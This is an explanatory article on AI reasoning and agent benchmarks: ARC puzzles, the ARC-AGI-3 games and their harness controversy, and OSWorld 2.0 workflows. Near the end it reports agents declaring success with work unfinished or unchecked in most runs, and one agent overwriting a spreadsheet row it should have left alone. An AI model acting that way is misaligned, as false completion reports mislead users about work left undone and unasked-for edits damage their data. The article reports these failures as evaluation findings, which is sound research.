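A model first described each picture separately, so that no description could reveal a pattern across pictures. A model then solved the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a set of small ARC-like puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. The effect was much larger on ACRE, a test in which the solver works out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, scored 22% alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%, so most of the gap between the two models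 on this test came from perception.

The evidence that perception causes the failures is weaker for grid puzzles. Wang and colleagues traced 39 of GPT-4o's 44 failures in a Mini-ARC sample to perception, but they classified each failure by its earliest mistake. If GPT-4o misread a grid, the failure counted only as one of perception, even if the model would also have missed the rule. With descriptions, GPT-4o still failed four fifths of the Mini-ARC puzzles.

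ARC Prize's standard tests also give models the grids as text, so trouble with pictures can't directly explain low official scores. Text can obscure shapes too, though, because a vertical line becomes numbers spread over several rows. Wang and colleagues point out that people also find the puzzles far harder as lists of numbers.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated each puzzle as the task of turning one image into another. Their vision model, trained only on ARC data and updated by test-time training, scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, level with the average online worker's 60.2% within two tries. The result suggests that building two-dimensional structure into a model helps it solve these puzzles. It doesn't show whether the network found the intended rules, because the score counts only correct grids.

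### Where people and models go wrong

Different concepts were difficult for models and people. On puzzles about cleaning up stray cells, people scored 89%, while o3 scored 46.7% when given the puzzles as text. On counting puzzles, people scored 61%, o3 80% and Gemini 86.7%. Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between the concepts that were hard for people and those that were hard for models. They suggest that the size of the answer matters. The answer to a counting puzzle is often only a short row of cells, while a clean-up puzzle requires the solver to reproduce most of the grid without error.

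The wording of the rules also differed, with people writing more about objects and shapes, and models more about cells, rows and values. The input could explain part of this difference, because people saw shapes and the models received rows of numbers.

*PotARCin*, a 2026 study from the same group, tested whether newer models could recognise wrong answers. On 50 new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong answers that people had made, but at most about 3% of any type generated by a program. People's mistakes often come from a plausible misreading of the rule, so they are harder to reject than a random change of colour. However, the puzzles' creators designed some of these wrong answers as traps. The test shows that models have trouble telling the intended rule from a similar but wrong one, but it does not show that they make the same mistakes as people.

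### Familiar codes

Gemini 3 used the ARC colour code unprompted, which shows that it was familiar with the format but not how much that familiarity raised its score. *ARC Prize 2025* asserts that "knowledge overfitting" is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, meaning that knowing the public puzzles helps a model solve similar hidden ones. The paper does not establish whether this is accidental or deliberate.

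Beger and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect in a small test. They replaced the digits in the public evaluation puzzles with symbols such as exclamation marks and question marks, which left every rule about shapes and colours intact. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

They interpret the drop as overfitting to the number format. The model might also have remembered some of the public puzzles in that form, or used shortcuts that depend on the size of the numbers. Symbols may also be harder to read, since language models often process a run of punctuation marks as one unit. Changing which digit stands for which colour would help separate these explanations, because it would remove the familiar code but keep the digits. GPT-5.2 still kept about four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score and two thirds of its ARC-AGI-2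 score, so most of its success didn't depend on the usual digits.

Familiarity also affects how models approach the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models explained new mechanics by comparing them with Tetris, Frogger and other known games.

### Newer models

No 2026 study has repeated the grading of stated rules with the latest models, but two have tested in other ways whether a model that solves a puzzle reliably understands its rule.

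*PotARCin* tests whether a model can use a puzzle's rule in five ways beyond giving the ordinary answer: writing a program for it, judging whether five new pairs of grids follow it, inventing a pair, repairing a faulty pair, and working backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid. On the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84% to 89% of the ordinary answers right. Gemini passed all five further tests on 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. On the 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

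Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, since a model with an independent 88% chance on each would pass all five only 53% of the time. Models are also inconsistent when the kind of test stays the same. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed completely, five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while five rounds of a single kind of test did so in 20.2%. Most of the unreliability therefore appeared without any change in how the model had to use the rule. *PotARCin* also has no human scores on the five tests, so it can't show that people would do better.

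Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles on the ConceptARC concepts, with ten test grids each, and checked them by hand. They tested eight open-weight reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It got at least one grid right on 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23.2%. Most ARC puzzles have only one test grid, so results on them can greatly overstate how well a model grasps the rules.

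Not every failure means the model had the wrong rule. A model that always knew the rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Mistakes like this would have to be almost three times as common to account for the 23.2% by themselves.

The eight models averaged 54.4% on the public ConceptARC puzzles and 31.2% on the new ones. Mondorf and colleagues can't rule out contamination of the public set, which has been online since 2023. But the new puzzles may also be harder. For example, many of the new counting puzzles require drawing the count as stripes over the original grid instead of as a separate bar.

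The number of examples also makes a large difference. Mondorf and colleagues trained a version of the vision model by Hu and colleagues on the new puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it did so for 58.3%, presumably because the extra examples rule out many shortcuts.

Mondorf and colleagues also found signs of shared abstractions inside the models. They compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity on different puzzles. In up to 73% of comparisons, the activity was more alike for two puzzles with the same kind of operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, than for two with different operations. Chance would give 50%. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity barely changed the result. They haven't shown that the model uses these patterns to find its answers.

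### Can a shortcut survive a new grid?

ARC Prize uses hidden puzzles to guard against memorised answers. These puzzles also offer some protection against shortcuts, because a rule has to work on a grid whose answer the solver hasn't seen.

Figures from Beger and colleagues give a rough estimate of that protection. In the text condition with Python, o3 stated a shortcut for about 137 test grids and still got 76 of them right, or 55%. When it stated the intended rule, it got about 264 of 275 right, or 96%. One test grid exposes a little under half of the shortcuts. If a shortcut's chances of success on each grid were independent, about 17% of shortcuts would get three test grids right.

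Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Even with two tries per grid, it could hardly have done so by often using shortcuts that fail as frequently as o3's did. It must usually have found either the intended rule or one that gives the same answers on most new grids.

People also use shortcuts, and they might use more if they had to work from numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this on ConceptARC, but reply that they object to treating a high score as proof of humanlike abstraction. Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't require a solver to think like a person, so a shortcut that works on every new grid would count as a skill. Shortcuts based on colour numbers fit even that definition poorly, because they can fail when someone changes the numbers but not the picture.

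## 2026: ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

By early 2026, ARC Prize believed that training on ARC-like material had made even its hidden puzzles a weak test of novelty. On 25 March 2026 it launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with 135 small video games. Players get no instructions or stated goal.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked the games for similarity, and considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

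Twenty-five of the games are public, and the semi-private and private sets contain 55 each. The public games are easier and share few mechanics with the hidden ones, so practicing on the public games should help less than practicing on public puzzles did in earlier versions.

### One game from the first key press

In the public game ls20, the player looks down on a maze that contains a small block and a door with a symbol on it. Another symbol appears in a corner of the screen, along with a bar. By pressing a few keys, the player learns that the block moves and that each move shrinks the bar. When the block crosses a certain tile, the symbol in the corner rotates. The block can enter the door only if the two symbols match, and entering it completes the level. If the bar runs out first, the player loses one of three lives. Later levels add tiles that change the symbol's shape or colour.

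*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the games test, and ls20 requires all of them:

| Ability | What it involves | In ls20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Acting in order to get information | Pressing keys and stepping on unfamiliar tiles |
| Modelling | Predicting what an action will do | Working out that the tile rotates the symbol |
| Goal-setting | Deciding what to aim for without being told | Guessing that the symbols have to match at the door |
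| Planning | Choosing a series of actions and correcting it when needed | Finding a route that crosses the tile often enough before the bar runs out |

The first level of each game is a tutorial, so it is easy and can sometimes be completed by luck. A player pressing random keys has a 1 in 355 chance of completing the first level of the game ls20. For later levels, the designers wanted random play to succeed at most once in 10,000 tries.

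ARC Prize had reason to worry that an AI could score points by luck. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a contest that accompanied the early release of three games in July 2025. The winning entry, from the research company Tufa Labs, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried as many of them as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes a less random failure. Claude Opus 4.8 completed three levels of the game dc22, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth. It kept repeating the same clicks and went through five theories of how the game worked, each contradicting the others, without using what it saw to settle on one.

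### How the score works

ARC Prize scores the games by relative human action efficiency (RHAE). For each completed level, it divides the number of actions a typical person needed by the number the AI system needed, then squares the result:

> level score = min(1.15, human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the level score is (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%. To save money, ARC Prize stops an AI system after it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a completed level scores at least about 4%. An uncompleted level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

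Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In this invented game with five levels, the AI system gets stuck on level 4:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | not completed | 0% | 0 |
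| 5 | 5 | 40 | not reached | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 3.42 |

The game score is 3.42 ÷ 15, or about 23%, although the system completed three of the five levels. A second cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of completed levels, here 6 ÷ 15 = 40%, however quickly the system finished them. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The paper's text caps the score for a single level at 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows about 132%. The difference affects only how much a fast level can make up for a slow one, because no game can score more than 100%.

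An RHAE score reflects both how many levels a system completes and how few actions it uses, so it isn't the share of games won. A system would score 25% if it completed every level with twice as many actions as the human reference, or if it matched the reference in a quarter of the games and completed no levels in the others.

### The human study

ARC Prize tested members of the public in person at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's later account of the study gives 458. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for each completed game. Participants had one attempt at each game, and the testers asked them to finish after about 20 minutes. Participants received the same short prompt as the AI systems, and nobody told them that the study concerned AI.

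About ten people tried each game. A game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them completed every level, so ARC Prize's "100%" for people is a pooled figure, as it was for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize left out sessions in which people rushed through the games looking for easy ones, and this exclusion probably raised the success rates somewhat.

Individual people did much worse than 100%. ARC Prize's published records for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, show that people completed all levels in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The average of the completion rates for each game is 45%. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, compared with 6 of 13 for ls20 and 2 of 14 for bp35. The Algorithmic Bridge's claim that people "reliably score >90%" is hard to reconcile with these records.

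Partial credit changes the average only slightly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the same records to estimate that the average tester had an RHAE score of 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible given how many people didn't finish.

On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the human reference from the second-best person to the median finisher and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the reference on every level but one would still have scored below 100% overall. ARC Prize says the two changes together altered scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The effect must have been smaller for the models of March 2026, because the best score was 0.37% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3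 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and 0.50% after the change.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

These are the official scores on the semi-private games, with the March results as ARC Prize rescored them:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
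| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |

ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it at only one reasoning setting, below the maximum, so its best score might be higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* quotes ARC Prize figures of around 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. But Willison noted in September that Fable 5 still had no published result.

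The scores in this series are comparable only if ARC Prize kept its harness the same. In the spring, ARC Prize told models in its prompt that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. In September, it said its "Standard harness" carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. Both descriptions could apply to the same software, since a model can write notes in its reply, but the harness may still have changed in smaller ways in between. Only a very large change could explain a rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, but small differences between neighbouring models are less reliable.

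Differences between companies' interfaces can also complicate comparisons of their models. After the July results, people disputed whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, part of the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the interface.

### What a model remembers between moves

ARC Prize originally meant to exclude all harnesses from the official results. It wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of people who built software for these particular games. Models got a short prompt and no tools. ARC Prize believed that a future system with general intelligence wouldn't need outside help made for the task.

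Even a minimal harness determines what the model sees on each turn. OpenAI investigated Sol's low score and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again each time. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

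That limit of 175,000 characters holds no more than 42 frames, even at one character per cell, because each frame has 4,096 cells. A typical person needs about 50 actions for one of the later levels in the public game vc33, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching its end.

OpenAI reran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products:

| | Official harness in July | OpenAI's settings |
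|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Discarded after each action | Kept for later turns |
| History that has grown too long | Oldest messages dropped | Summarised ("compaction") |
| Sol's score on the 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |

With the new settings, the model also produced about a sixth as much output, presumably because it no longer had to reinterpret the game on every turn.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score is from the public games, which are easier than the semi-private games Opus 5 was scored on. Sol's official scores were 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the new settings raised both scores by the same factor, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, still behind Opus 5, though this is a rough projection. Sol's gain on the public games shows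 that OpenAI had found a real handicap, but not that Sol was the better player.

In response, Chollet ruled out any harness that developers had made for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings if the company offered them to all its customers and hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that letting companies use different settings made comparisons less even, but accepted this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

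The comparison with people supports Chollet's position. ARC Prize stresses that people and AI systems received identical information, but the people could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A test without that memory measures how well a model can manage with its own written notes, but it is a poor test of whether a model can learn a game as people do.

### Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for two harnesses. The second, the "Provider Adapter", keeps the model's reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. Astra ran in both at several levels of reasoning effort:

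| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% there even with reasoning effort set to "none". Astra seems to have struggled mainly with memory in the Standard harness, and extra reasoning on each turn only partly made up for this.

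The adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so the 99.9% is a legitimate result by Chollet's distinction. But it can't be compared with the earlier scores. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including TNW's, as the outlet later acknowledged. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

Either score probably puts Astra ahead of the average person. The estimated human average of 48% comes from the public games, and people should do worse on the harder semi-private ones. It is less clear whether Opus 5, at 30.2%, beats the average person, because ARC Prize hasn't published a human average for the games used to test it.

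In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer on average (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes this as "effectively reaching human parity", which if anything understates Astra's lead in actions. ARC Prize does not claim that the result makes Astra AGI.

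Counting actions favors a system that can think for any length of time between moves. The adapter run at high effort cost about $340 per game, if the bill is spread over the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people roughly $20 per game, including the attendance fee, so people were still far more efficient than Astra by cost. *ARC-AGI-3* defends using a single measure because actions can be compared directly between people and machines, and because taking few actions also means little exposure to risk.

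ARC Prize also examined how Astra played and found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game state and plan its moves. In July, Opus 5 had similarly translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections. In the Standard harness, a model keeps nothing of its earlier thinking except its written notes, so concise notation is useful there.

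Other companies have since reported near-perfect results with Opus 5. NVIDIA describes an agent system that raised the model's score from 30% to 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler one, which records every move in a log outside the model's context and retrieves only the relevant parts. Outsiders can't download the semi-private games, so both companies probably used the public ones. ARC Prize warns against reading much into public scores and has released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves. Still, both systems address the problem OpenAI found in July, so Opus 5 plausibly lost many points in the official test because it lacked memory.

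### Do the gains carry over to other games?

ARC Prize based its original case against harnesses on an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses using only the public games ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested them on the full public set. A Duke University team's harness let a model write Python code to search its record of past moves. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In bp35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

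ARC Prize concludes that the performance of such harnesses on games their builders have seen doesn't transfer to unseen games. The Decoder likewise describes tr87 as known and bp35 as unfamiliar, but neither is among the three games the Duke team worked with. The harness therefore appears to have transferred almost perfectly to one new game and not at all to another. These two results are better evidence that a harness's benefit is unpredictable than that it disappears outside the games the harness was built for.

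How hard the games are for people doesn't explain the difference either. Only 2 of 14 people completed bp35, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87, but at least 10 of the 14 completed six or more levels of bp35. Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on bp35, so it made almost no progress in a game whose early levels most people completed.

Newer models may have improved at unfamiliar games in general or mainly at this benchmark. ARC Prize attributed the jump to stronger logical reasoning, but Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Guanghan Ning tested whether the improvement carried over to Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3, and its score of 43.4 was level with those of Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

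In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data for this genre of game, although no one can tell from Witness what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the first game might not test novelty and that the second could be an isolated setback. He pointed out that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by much less. He expected interactive games to develop as coding tests had, with models first trained most heavily on the best-known benchmark and then gaining wider ability as new cases appeared.

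The two gains are hard to compare because RHAE squares efficiency. Halving the number of actions on a level quadruples its score, so a moderate improvement in play can produce a much larger gain on ARC-AGI-3 than on a test with another scoring rule. Opus 5 scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but that doesn't mean it was 20 times as good at learning games. It is still reasonable to suspect that Opus 5 was trained on similar games, but confirming this would require results from many more private games.

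### The 2026 contest and ARC-AGI-4

Harness design is also central to this year's prize contest. ARC Prize awarded $37,500 for the best entries up to 30 June but did not give their scores in the announcement. Tufa Labs won first place with a system in which an open model with 27 billion parameters plays by writing and running Python. The team reported that its handmade tools lowered the score and that the model did better when left to improvise. The second- and third-place entries both showed Google's open model Gemma pictures of the board and asked it for the next moves. The third-place entry could also generate several candidate actions and choose among them, but this feature was switched off in its best run.

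These results suggest that elaborate harnesses aren't necessarily better, at least with small models. A second round of prizes closed on 30 September, and ARC Prize will announce the final results on 4 December 2026.

ARC Prize began work on a successor before scores on ARC-AGI-3 had risen much. OnPageNews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026) reported in April that the organisation was looking for an engineer to lead ARC-AGI-4. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), which summarises an interview with Knoop, ARC Prize plans to release a new version every year up to the fifth. On that schedule, ARC-AGI-4 would appear in 2027.

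## 2026: OSWorld 2.0 and hour-long computer tasks

When XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 83% on the original OSWorld. *OSWorld 2.0* argues that this score overstates what agents can do at work, because the original tasks are short, rarely involve more than one or two programs, and reward self-contained actions. An agent that can duplicate two slides, for example, may still be unable to prepare and file an expense claim. The new benchmark consists of 108 longer workflows like the expense claim.

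A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours to complete an OSWorld 2.0 workflow, roughly 48 times as long as a task in the first OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 318 tool calls (single actions such as clicks) per workflow, while tasks in the first OSWorld took about 30.

### What makes the workflows long

A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the workflows. They studied each program, then drew on forum discussions, tutorials and their own work. The designers also asked a language model for ideas, but it tended to propose unrealistic files and chains of unrelated operations. The designers wanted later steps to depend on earlier ones, so they did not accept workflows that only repeated a step many times.

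OSWorld 2.0 includes 31 websites built for the benchmark, including a mock email service, a bank and a team chat. Because the designers control the content of these sites, they avoid the changing layouts and bot blocks that broke tasks in the first OSWorld. They can also change a task while the agent is working on it. In one workflow, the agent fills in a purchase-order form under rules that a manager has posted in the team chat. One new message then allows an exception, and another raises the hardware spending limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the chat only at the start will follow outdated rules.

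In 43 of the 108 workflows, the agent has to recover hidden state, meaning information that is missing from the request and that no single obvious source contains. New information arrives during only 10 workflows, and only 6 require the agent to notice a problem and ask the user about it. A language model plays the user and is given only a few facts about the task.

### One expense claim from start to finish

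In one workflow, the user wants to claim back the costs of attending a conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The reimbursement policy is already open, along with the user's email, bank account and expense portal. The agent took 493 steps:

| Step | Where | What the agent found or did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Policy document | Read the account code for each kind of expense and the rules for attachments |
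| 97 | Email | Opened a receipt for three nights in San Diego, $1,230.62 |
| 102 | Email | Opened a second receipt, which lists $1,846.00 for four nights, $260.61 for service and $247.38 in tax before the total of $2,353.99 |
| 139 | An earlier expense report | Found the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else |
| 249 | Bank account | Matched four travel charges with the receipts |
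| 274 | Terminal | Wrote a Python script that assembled three documents of evidence |
| 290 | Expense portal | Filled in the first page of the new claim |
| 492 | Expense portal | Submitted the claim with five expense lines and the three documents |

The agent scored 0.76 out of 1. The paper doesn't list this workflow's individual checkpoints, but it reports that the agent got details of the location for the daily allowance wrong and left some images out of the attachments. An accounts department might well return the claim because of these errors.

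### Full completion and partial score

Each workflow averages about 27 checkpoints. Each checkpoint passed adds a weighted amount to the partial score, and full completion requires passing all of them. As on the first OSWorld, only the final state of the computer counts. Scripts check most of it, and a language model judges the rest, including things like whether an email suits its purpose. The parts judged by the model make up about 12% of the total points.

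The expense claim adds 0.76 to the total from which the benchmark calculates the average partial score, but nothing to full completion.

The two measures can differ widely even for a very reliable agent. Suppose every task has 20 equal checkpoints and an agent passes each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average partial score is 95%, but the chance of passing all 20 is:

> 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

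Full completion is therefore 36%. To complete 90% of such tasks, the agent would have to pass each checkpoint about 99.5% of the time.

Real checkpoints aren't independent, since one misread amount can spoil several later entries. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently at that rate, it would have completed practically nothing, yet it completed 20.6% of the tasks. Its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. On those it didn't complete, it earned about 43% of the points:

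> (54.8 − 20.6) ÷ (100 − 20.6) ≈ 0.43

Knowing one measure is therefore not enough to work out the other.

### Results on the two measures

These are the main results from June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps. "Batched" means the model could take several actions in one step.

| Model | Actions per step | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
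| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | $36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 |

Opus 4.8 completed about eight more of the 108 tasks than GPT-5.5, a lead of 7.6 percentage points. That lead could be due to chance, because with so few tasks the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 points either way, if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Opus 4.8 also cost more. The total bill divided by the number of completed tasks was about $350 for Opus 4.8 and about $200 for GPT-5.5.

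Comparing models at the same step limit can mislead when some batch several actions into one step and others don't. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives partial scores at three limits. GPT-5.5, which always batches, scored 46.7% at 150 steps and 49.5% at 500. Opus 4.7, which takes one action per step, rose from 20.3% to 49.1%. The gap at 150 steps overstates GPT-5.5's advantage because Opus was allowed far fewer actions.

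Newer models have much higher partial scores. At 500 steps, Yutori lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 at 70.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.7%. Yutori sells agents and includes its own model, Navigator n2, on the list at 65.2%.

OpenAI reports the same 72.6% for Astra, so its figure is evidently a partial score too. OpenAI's score for Sol is 65.7%, three points higher than Yutori's. In OpenAI's simulations of response times, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, 47% less than Sol, which implies about 75 minutes for Sol.

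None of these newer scores can be compared with Opus 4.8's 20.6%, which is a full-completion rate. If Astra earned 43% of the points on the tasks it didn't complete, as Opus 4.8 did, a partial score of 72.6% would mean that it completed about 52% of tasks. If it earned 60% on them, that figure would be about 32%. Epoch AI charts full-completion rates from the official leaderboard, but according to Yutori, XLANG Lab had not updated that leaderboard between 25 June and early September.

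The model that judges the work can also differ between evaluations. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and as the simulated user, after Sonnet agreed with human judges on 98.5% of checkpoints in a trial. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which adds command-line tools to the usual mouse and keyboard actions, used Qwen 3.7-Plus to do the tasks, judge them and simulate the user. A model might be lenient towards its own work, although the judge determines only a small part of the score.

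### Where the agents went wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to agents losing track of the task, and few to a basic inability to click or write code. In the purchase-order workflow, for example, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 preserved the workbook but missed an approval that arrived late.

Agents also guessed when they should have asked the user. In one visa application task, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate, while weaker agents submitted an incomplete application. The evidence for this is limited because only six tasks call for asking the user a question.

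Skipped checks were much more common. GPT-5.5 labeled the runs of four models, including its own, and people verified the labels. Each model stopped too early or declared success with important work unfinished or unchecked in 75% to 83% of its runs. The models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

The same labels cast some doubt on the claim that basic screen control was no longer a problem. They record trouble reading or locating things on the screen in 46% of Opus 4.7's runs and 20% of GPT-5.5's, though this trouble did not necessarily cause the failure. GPT-5.5 may have avoided much of it by working mainly through code and files, which it did on 77 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus.

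The designers also conclude that agents are weakest where they must recover and maintain hidden state. The raw scores don't show this clearly:

| Feature of the task | Tasks | Opus 4.7, partial / full | GPT-5.5, partial / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state to recover | 43 | 50.4% / 18.6% | 47.3% / 14.0% |
| Many items to keep consistent | 43 | 52.5% / 11.6% | 50.6% / 14.0% |
| Conflicting information | 39 | 48.0% / 15.4% | 51.4% / 20.5% |
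| New information during the task | 10 | 45.1% / 30.0% | 46.2% / 30.0% |
| Precise position or timing | 45 | 43.9% / 13.3% | 51.2% / 11.1% |
| Editing of images, sound, video or 3D models | 30 | 44.0% / 13.3% | 47.0% / 6.7% |

Both models completed 30% of the tasks in which new information arrives, about twice their overall rate, but there are only ten such tasks. The designers base their conclusion on a separate reading of each run to determine whether the agent had reached the difficulty and failed because of it. This identifies causes better than comparing averages, because a task can have several difficult features at once, but it depends more on judgement.

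Full completion fell sharply on the longest tasks:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

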